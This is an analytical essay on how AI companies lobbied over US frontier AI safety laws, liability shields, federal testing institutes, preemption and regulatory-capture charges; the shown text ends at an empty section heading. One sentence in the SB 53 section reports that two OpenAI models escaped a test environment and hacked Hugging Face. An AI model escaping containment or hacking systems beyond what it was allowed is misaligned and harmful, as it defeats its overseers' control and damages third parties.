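SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued them for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm the bill's most controversial provision.

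OpenAI signed the July 2024 letter on authorizing AISI. About three weeks later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his reply, Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving away. He also said that California had passed its data privacy law without waiting for Congress, and that SB 1047 mostly asked companies to formalize safety tests they had already promised to perform.

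Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta was especially concerned about the models it released for anyone to download and modify. Trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress campaigned against it. Microsoft, a member of TechNet, was less visible.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked Wiener in July to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and to rely instead on holding developers liable after a catastrophe. Wiener accepted many of its changes, and in August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic preferred liability to supervision, which is nearly the opposite of what critics accuse the industry of wanting. A year later, it still complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" the 2024 effort.

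Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Three weeks later, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the letter asking Congress to authorize an institute. None of the bills for that institute gave it powers comparable to those in SB 1047.

### Disclosure laws without the liability

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Wiener presented the bill as a shift from liability toward transparency.

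Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it that month. The bill's opponents included the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. The Consumer Technology Association had signed the October 2024 letter supporting the federal institute, but it opposed a state disclosure law with modest fines as well as liability. The bill's full set of duties applies only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. The head of Elicit, a much smaller AI company, supported the bill in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

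OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. In August 2026, however, it asked California to make the law stricter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behavior during training and evaluation, and to improve their security. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

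Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from newer competitors. OpenAI had already spent heavily on the safeguards such rules would require, so the rules would now cost its rivals more. But start-ups would face these costs only if the rules eventually covered smaller companies, and in 2025 OpenAI had asked California to exempt them. The request fits a desire to make large rivals bear the same costs at least as well as it fits a desire to hold back start-ups. It could also have been an attempt to repair OpenAI's reputation, and Kimura thought the safeguards might be needed.

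New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed a weaker version in December. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the bill lost its original audit requirement during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The removal of a specific safeguard while companies were lobbying is close to the kind of evidence that would support a charge of capture. A critic would still need to show which companies asked for the change and that the audits would have worked.

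Illinois then passed SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It largely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The law also sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies must maintain an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give their directors quarterly summaries of the concerns raised.

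OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, which passed the Illinois House 110 to 0. An Anthropic official praised its "enforceable accountability" in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). CCIA, which had praised the Senate's institute bill a few months earlier, opposed SB 315, as did NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. They argued that nobody had yet certified any auditors or agreed on how to audit an AI developer. NYU Stern replied that the industry had until 2028 to work this out.

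Even the audit requires less of companies than SB 1047 would have. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework, not whether the model is safe. NYU Stern points out that some companies' frameworks are so vague that an auditor could hardly find a violation. One company, for example, promises only that it "may also solicit external expert input".

### Bills about lawsuits

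Illinois was also considering SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these harms: killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, destroying property worth $1 billion or more, and using AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

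The shield would have covered the worst accidents and left smaller ones to ordinary injury law, so a developer could have had less reason to prevent a larger accident than a smaller one. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that an attacker uses to do $900 million of damage, and a court would hold the developer responsible in one case out of four. Its expected liability is $225 million. If the damage rises to $1.1 billion, its expected liability falls to zero, because the shield protects a developer that was careless but not reckless.

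OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since the bill's liability shield applied only to critical harms. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held companies to a very low standard.

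Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and report incidents. The bill would also make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. This support suggests that Anthropic doesn't oppose all liability, though harm to children is a smaller financial risk for Anthropic than for a company with more young users.

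SB 3444 was still in committee in April and faced a 24 April deadline, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). There is no sign that it went further. In its federal blueprint in June, OpenAI called for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The emphasis had clearly changed, although OpenAI could say that the Illinois shield wasn't a blanket one because it had conditions. Khan objects that OpenAI states liability as a single principle in the blueprint but specifies preemption in much more detail.

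Members of Congress proposed stronger liability that autumn. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released the draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A developer can limit its customers' claims by contract, but it has no contract with third parties such as a patient hurt in an attack on a hospital.

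Some legislators support both an institute and developer liability. Trahan had also co-written the draft that would authorize CAISI. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-sponsored the Senate's institute bill, produced a draft in March that would impose a duty of care on developers and make them liable for foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

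None of these proposals is law, but stricter law has become more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Within days of the election, the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed both SB 53 and SB 315, was calling on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, 2026). That fits an attempt to head off stricter law, but the Chamber could also have been adjusting to a Congress that might finally act.

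### The companies' objections

Companies complain that they can't predict what a court will count as reasonable care, because experts don't agree on how to test a frontier model. That is true, but courts face the same difficulty with any new technology. A public institute could reduce this uncertainty by publishing standards for judges to use. If uncertainty is a company's only real objection, it should become more willing to accept liability as those standards improve.

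Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a harder case. Ball points out that their developers often can't monitor how people use them, and that users can usually remove the safeguards cheaply. That could be a reason for a developer to take more care before a release it can't reverse. But researchers and small companies gain a lot from open models, and the developer earns little of that value, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might stop releasing models that do more good than harm. Wiener partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

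Google told the White House in March 2025 that developers often see little of how others use their models and should not be responsible for misuse. This argument is persuasive for misuse nobody could have foreseen, but less so for the hospital attack, because the developer could have tested for it without knowing who the attacker would be. The attacker is also unlikely to have $1 billion, so if the developer pays nothing, the hospitals and their patients bear the loss.

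The companies' last main objection is that state laws conflict, but so far the frontier safety laws mostly don't. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three states' laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. The objection is stronger for the hundreds of other state AI bills and for any laws the states pass later.

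### Federal testing in exchange for relief

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would share models and knowledge with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. In return, the companies would get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures.

OpenAI made a more specific offer to California that August. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom to consider a developer compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European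 code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so it would already have qualified as compliant while the legislature was still writing the law.

Lehane mainly argued that federal evaluators have classified information and national security expertise that a state lacks. This is a good reason to let CAISI do the testing, but SB 53 didn't require California to test anything. A CAISI evaluation doesn't give the public a safety framework to read or protect an employee who reports a danger. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the offer "regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the least demanding set of rules.

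California adopted only a narrow version of the idea. The state may accept compliance with a federal standard for reporting incidents, if that standard is at least as strict as its own.

Other proposals would protect companies from lawsuits if they obtained private certification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this immunity a "carrot" that, if offered in return for audits and disclosure, could encourage companies to be open about their practices. Ball's certification plan would require a heightened standard of care, and its safe harbour would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

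Ball wants several certifiers to compete, with government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, described how such a race could happen in a comment on Anthropic's October draft. Bullock argued that if evaluators don't need a licence, they will compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A safe harbour would make this worse, because a company would be buying protection from lawsuits along with the certificate.

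### The campaign to override state laws

Preemption would give companies the same relief without an agreement. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly supported the ban, and Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Supporters tried again with a shorter version. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress in January to preempt such laws temporarily while it developed a national framework. The coalition argued that a few states were in effect writing rules for the whole country and that start-ups couldn't afford to comply with them all. It assured Congress that existing laws would continue to apply.

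That assurance depends on the wording of the bill. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that one preemption proposal would have blocked ordinary injury claims as well as new AI statutes, because the Supreme Court treats such claims as a form of regulation. Victims would then have had no one to sue, even over a death that the developer could easily have prevented. A bill that hardly mentions lawsuits might therefore protect a company from them.

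Bullock supports federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the Obernolte-Trahan draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought the bill would do more harm than good as written because it preempted state law so broadly.

Preemption also makes the companies' endorsements of state laws harder to interpret. OpenAI praised SB 315 as an example of the "reverse federalism" it wants. A company that wants this has a reason to support similar laws in several states, because Congress could use them as a moderate model for a federal law that overrides them.

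Anthropic's conduct is harder to reconcile. In May 2026 it endorsed SB 315, which includes audits. By October it was circulating a draft bill that would override state laws on outside evaluation, apparently ending SB 315's audits before the first one had taken place. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz replied that when a company circulates a bill, it shows legislators what it would settle for.

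### Lobbying and election money

Companies that lobby Congress must report each quarter how much they spent and which bills and subjects they discussed. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta's total also covers issues such as privacy and children's safety. Companies don't have to report whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how they divided the money between subjects, so the totals don't show how much a company spent asking for a bigger CAISI or fighting liability. Lobbying of state legislatures appears in separate state records.

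Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for a single national AI policy, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, over ten times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

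Anthropic has reportedly given $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, whose organization ARI led the 2024 letters, is one of the group's leaders. Anthropic is therefore funding a political ally of the institute as well as lobbying for its own bills.

These sums are much stronger evidence than a signature on a letter that the donors cared about the outcome, but their motives are unclear from the sums alone. Anthropic might want strict rules because it fears an AI race, or because it expects to cope with them better than its competitors. Brockman gave his own money, so his donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Anthropic's corporate gift is about Anthropic.

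### Firm by firm

| Firm or group | Federal institute | State safety laws | Liability | Relief from state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed all three 2024 letters; wants a stronger CAISI | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53; endorsed SB 315; later asked for a stricter SB 53 | Backed the SB 3444 shield in April 2026; called for liability for severe harms in June | Offered federal testing in exchange in 2025 |
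| Anthropic | Signed the October 2024 letter and the 2025 funding letter | Qualified support for SB 1047 after amendments; endorsed SB 53 and SB 315 | Opposed SB 3444; backed liability for harm to children | Opposed the ten-year ban; its 2026 draft would override some laws |
| Google | Signed the October 2024 letter; lets CAISI test its models | Opposed SB 1047 | Rejects responsibility for misuse by others | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
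| Meta | Signed the July and October 2024 letters | Opposed SB 1047 | Objected to the burden on open-weight models | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Microsoft | Signed all three 2024 letters; lets CAISI test its models | Left most of the public argument to trade groups | No prominent position of its own | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban |
| Trade groups | Many asked Congress to authorize it | Several opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and SB 315 | Opposed SB 1047 | Many want a single federal standard |

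In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta supported an AI safety institute while opposing liability. That pattern still describes CCIA, but it fits Anthropic poorly, and since 2026 it has been too simple for OpenAI, which now accepts compulsory audits and fines. In the states, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly endorsed duties with predictable costs. OpenAI resisted open-ended damages for longer than it resisted disclosure, and neither company has given up on a federal law that would override state laws.

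A company could follow this pattern simply because it dislikes unpredictable costs. OpenAI's 2025 offers are better evidence that it wanted to use the institute to avoid other rules, because a company that only valued the tests would not have needed to ask for anything in return. But OpenAI has continued to let CAISI test its models even though it never got the broad exemption it asked for.

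## What critics say about capture, and the replies

Critics mean different things when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. Some fear that the companies will obtain safety rules so expensive that only the largest developers can follow them. Others fear that the companies will avoid real rules by agreeing to voluntary tests. Many of the accusations since 2025 don't apply to a testing institute, because they concern other things the companies have requested, such as compulsory audits and a joint slowdown.

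### Rules that small rivals can't afford

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He claimed that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked him, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

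In March 2026 Sacks explained the charge more fully, saying that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, reported that he thought the motive might be ideological. But he still called the result capture, because it would give big companies "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". In August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues for approval while China went ahead. When Amodei asked Congress for audits and risk assessments on 30 November, Sacks replied that a big developer with one family of models could absorb such fixed costs, but businesses that build many small custom models could not, as VandeHei and Allen report.

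His point about fixed costs is sound. But by his standard, safety tests for new drugs would also count as capture, even if they benefit the public on balance.

Amodei's main reply is that the rules Anthropic supports don't apply to small companies. In an August 2026 post on X, he cited the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53. SB 1047 had a lower threshold, and Anthropic had objected to it. He added that Anthropic wanted CAISI to test the most advanced models more rigorously than less advanced ones, and wanted any slowdown to affect only the leaders. Both measures would help Anthropic's challengers.

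This is a good answer for most start-ups. The $5 million of compliance costs in the earlier example would be only 1 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached the SB 53 threshold. Still, Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them extra compliance work. One possible reason is that large customers may demand the same audits from every supplier, whatever the law requires.

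Exemptions can also make a safety law less effective. Mondaq notes that a threshold based on development costs could miss cheap but capable models. Safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify. If legislators lowered the threshold to cover these models, the law would also apply to the small developers that Sacks wants to protect. Protecting competition therefore conflicts with covering every dangerous model, even if nobody is seeking regulatory capture.

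Conservative commentator Erick Erickson argues in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) that liability would cost Anthropic more than audits, because an audit is a fixed cost but damages grow with the harm a product does. He points out that Amodei omitted product liability from his September essay on slowing AI development. From the left, in *Organized Money*, Dayen and Stoller (2026) sum up what the AI giants want as money and "absolutely no liability".

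That describes OpenAI fairly well in April 2026, when it backed the Illinois liability shield, but not Anthropic, which opposed it.

Erickson also argues that a federal approval process based on model size would let Anthropic through and stop start-ups. A size threshold would normally burden Anthropic and spare start-ups, since small models wouldn't need approval. His concern about Meta is harder to answer. Meta is far too big for any small-company exemption, and he says its open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rule that made open-weight models hard to release could therefore protect Anthropic and OpenAI from a large rival. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models but address their particular risks. Whether the rules did both would depend on what a developer had to prove before releasing a model it couldn't recall.

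Other critics make the charge more broadly. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, Miller expects the next breakthroughs to come from small developers and accuses Amodei of building a "protective moat". Coulter (2026) argues in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* that AI companies benefit from alarmism.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies with a comparison to restaurants. San Francisco regulates them heavily but still has more than 3,000. Kahn admits that large chains probably find compliance easier, but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules than without them.

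Few companies compete in frontier AI, mainly because training a leading model requires so much computing power. A few million dollars of compliance costs would add little to that barrier, but they could matter much more to a company that adapts a small model for dentists.

### Investors and competitors on both sides

Several of the critics would gain if the companies' proposals failed. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups benefit when start-ups have fewer rules to follow.

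In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published by Cohere on 13 September 2026, the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading developers of trying to form a "cartel". Cohere competes with them, and its *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as rivals. Gomez has other commercial reasons to distrust the American companies. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports his warning to that effect, which also gives customers outside the United States a reason to choose Cohere over its American rivals.

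Defenders can have interests too. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in response to Sacks, and Fortune (2025) notes that Hoffman's firm had invested in the company. The journalist Reed Albergotti, who mentions no such stake, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. He called the accusation "a convenient line" for some of Anthropic's competitors.

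None of this refutes Sacks or Gomez. Anyone can check whether an audit costs a small company proportionally more, no matter who makes the claim. An accuser's interests matter more when outsiders can't check the claim. In August, for example, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might become the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied it, and no public evidence shows who is right.

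Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few companies define them, and his argument doesn't depend on secondhand reports. His first example is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, gave three of them official status without publishing criteria that others could meet. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three agencies with that status. The agencies collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that later helped cause the financial crisis.

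Gomez is warning about private evaluators with official status. Cohere signed the October 2024 letter and endorsed the House bill for a public institute, so it is hard to count him among the critics who see the institute as a product of capture.

### Companies that write their own rules

Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the AI industry doesn't need to capture an agency, because big business created the regulations and already has "custody" of them. Noah (2026), writing from the left, agrees in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Congress shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but he also calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed.

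Plenty of evidence shows that the companies have tried to write the rules. By July 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but not on how much Washington should control (Constantin, 2026, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Anthropic then drafted a bill. Amodei has again asked the government to apply his proposals to every frontier company (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*), and has pointed out that Anthropic already follows some of them.

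The White House accord of 29 September comes closest to what Carney describes. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the companies made a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to their own boards. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. Techdirt reported that the administration didn't plan to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models, but had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a briefing on it.

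Google's proposal for an industry-funded regulator raises the same concern. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea when Hassabis proposed it in the summer. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that inspired the proposal, enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the SEC supervises FINRA and approves its work. AI has no comparable body of federal law. The paper also cites the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

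Defenders can reply that drafting a rule doesn't guarantee it will pass. Congress has enacted none of the companies' plans, and Anthropic promised to revise its draft after safety advocates attacked it. The companies also disagree with one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a report that Zuckerberg privately told Trump a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, while his competitors were publicly praising the idea.

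A company can also propose a good rule, since it may know better than a legislator where its models are likely to fail. Carney's argument is most convincing for the accord, because nobody outside the companies can enforce it. The argument is weaker for a bill that legislators can amend in public.

### Tests in place of laws

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that self-regulation won't be enough to make AI companies act in the public interest. Yew and Judge make the most detailed argument that safety work itself can displace law. They start from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu about file-sharing programs such as Napster. Wu described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. A company can design its product so that the law doesn't apply or is hard to enforce, which he called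 avoidance. Or it can get the law changed, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology to do both.

Their first three cases are about avoidance.

In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to combine encrypted data to find out whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Their method, private set intersection, lets two parties find the entries that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. Google said neither side could see the other's identifiable information. Many privacy laws cover only identifiable information, so a company can argue that those laws don't apply, even though it has learned more about how to influence shoppers.

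Federated learning trains a model on users' own devices and sends the company only the resulting updates. The company has less private data to lose or misuse, but regulators also have less to inspect. In 2021 Google told the European Union that such techniques would make it difficult to comply with the draft AI Act's rules on training data or to give officials direct access to the datasets. The final law doesn't explicitly exempt these techniques.

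Companies can train models on synthetic data, which is often generated by another model. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as designed to avoid infringing copyright, but up to 14 percent of its training images may have come from Midjourney, a model trained on real images. Vendors also sell synthetic data as anonymous. *Position* (2026), which builds on Yew and Judge's argument, notes that two common security certificates, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, cover how a vendor handles data but don't verify that its synthetic data protects anyone's privacy. A buyer could easily mistake these certificates for proof that it does.

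These cases concern privacy and copyright, so they are relevant here mainly as examples of how a protective technology can weaken a law. Yew and Judge's other three cases concern attempts to change the law, and one directly involves the safety institutes.

**Open source.** Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation. The final law includes an exemption, though not for high-risk systems. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions in California's SB 1047. Open-source AI has no settled definition, so a company may be able to claim lighter treatment for a model that is only partly open. Of the six cases, this is the closest to evidence of influence, because Google asked for an exemption and EU legislators granted one, though they may have done so for their own reasons.

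**Evaluations.** Frontier developers promise to add certain safeguards if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, and they present the tests as scientific enough to rely on. But when legislators propose binding rules, the companies call the science of testing "nascent". OpenAI made this argument in 2023, and Amodei made it about SB 1047 in 2024. Governments and companies then pay for research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous and a law seem less urgent.

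Yew and Judge think safety institutes can become part of this loop. An institute that tests models alongside the companies lends the government's authority to a system the companies designed. Its role could then shift from making AI safe to convincing the public that private commitments are enough. They note that the UK institute often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them. They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude".

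Some alignment techniques, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, use one AI system to supervise another. In Constitutional AI, a model judges outputs against written principles. Yew and Judge argue that presenting this as safety without human involvement hides the people who label data and test models, and makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. A document from the European Parliament's archives described the technique as ensuring that a model follows its principles. A legislator might take that description as a reason to require less human oversight.

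Yew and Judge show how a safety measure could also help a company resist regulation. They don't claim that these technologies fail to protect people, or show that they have prevented a particular law. The same technologies can also make companies easier to scrutinize. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the nonprofit OpenMined used privacy technology to let outsiders examine AI systems without exposing private data or trade secrets. One project studied social media recommendations, and another evaluated frontier models with the UK institute.

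The argument about nascent science need not be a trick either. A test that wrongly labels one safe model in five as dangerous could still help a company decide which models to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. Anthropic also used the argument to ask California for liability instead of prescriptive rules, not for voluntary standards alone. By June 2026 it no longer thought disclosure laws were enough. The Decoder reports that Amodei, citing his company's experience with the model Claude Mythos Preview, called for compulsory tests like those for aircraft. That is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would call the science immature forever, although its October draft bill was much weaker.

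The companies' responses to particular laws give critics better evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, contrasts the government's reliance on industry expertise with the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047. OpenAI's 2025 offer to California is even clearer evidence that a company tried to use the government's AI safety institute in place of a law, though the attempt mostly failed.

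Defenders of the institute reply that any later regulator will need its expertise. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, but that a technology with major effects on national security will inevitably need some government oversight. LawAI concludes that it makes sense to build the ability to respond before choosing the response. It reports that the debate in Germany has been moving towards an institute with a purely technical mandate, and that interest groups want this institute to be clearly separate from the regulators. Its findings would inform government decisions, but the institute wouldn't enforce them.

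In the United States, the Obernolte-Trahan draft and OpenAI's blueprint both build on CAISI and would be harder to propose without it. But both would override state laws, so CAISI could end up supporting a stronger federal rule that displaces a state one.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) questions whether the expertise would be good enough, and argues that a model's scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, don't show how it will behave in use. If so, a licensing agency that relied on such scores would have the same problem as a voluntary institute. Liability would be less affected, because a court can look at harm that has occurred. Institutes also do more than calculate scores. In 2025, CAISI's evaluators found security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, which the companies could fix regardless of how well benchmarks predict behavior.

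Tech Policy Press published another argument that weak regulation is as bad as none. The proposed alternatives include bans on the worst uses of AI, limits on data collection, strong antitrust enforcement, and testing systems before release and throughout their use. Even opponents of weak regulation may therefore need something like a testing institute.

### Cooperation on safety as a cartel

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices to verify it. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Competitors who agree to limit output can break American antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to "mediate or at least enable" the discussions. Erickson considers this request the strongest evidence of capture.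 Sacks told the companies to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

A joint slowdown could be profitable even if it did nothing for safety. Suppose two developers each spend $3 billion on a new model every six months, or $6 billion a year, mainly to keep customers from leaving for the other. If both agree to release a model every nine months instead, each spends $4 billion a year and saves $2 billion. Neither loses customers to the other, but customers wait longer for better models.

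Two companies that sincerely wanted more time for safety tests would save the same money, so the saving doesn't reveal their motive. Better evidence would be what they did with the extra three months and whether a third company could overtake them. Amodei says he would let challengers catch up, but a cartel that allowed this could lose its customers to them. A slowdown that never applied to the challengers, however, would stop working as a safety measure once they caught up. A law that bound everyone would solve that problem and also protect the leaders' profits. This is a good reason for a public agency, not the companies, to decide how long any delay should last.

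A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown. The case concerns possible harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can legally publish similar opinions. Altman's quick commitment may help the plaintiffs. Continued improvement in the companies' models may help the defense, and VandeHei and Allen wrote in December that models were growing more powerful by the day.

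Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for joint safety measures. Its effect on the public would depend on what it covers. An exemption limited to sharing test results and incident reports would let companies warn each other about dangers without letting them agree on release dates. If it also covered agreements on release dates, it would allow the arrangement in the example, even if the companies did no extra testing.

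Gomez thinks broad exemptions invite abuse. He cites the one that European carmakers obtained in 1985, after arguing that cars were so complex and important to safety that manufacturers needed to control who sold and repaired them. The exemption gave carmakers power over the separate business of selling and repairing cars.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Sacks described METR as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Erickson expects nonprofits with the same donors to supply a future agency's experts. Shared donors are a fair reason to ask who chooses and pays an evaluator, though they don't prove that it is biased. Anthropic's June framework proposed that the government assign evaluators at random. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. A public institute is another solution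 because taxpayers pay its staff, so the complaint about METR is partly an argument for giving CAISI more money.

### Catastrophe and present harms

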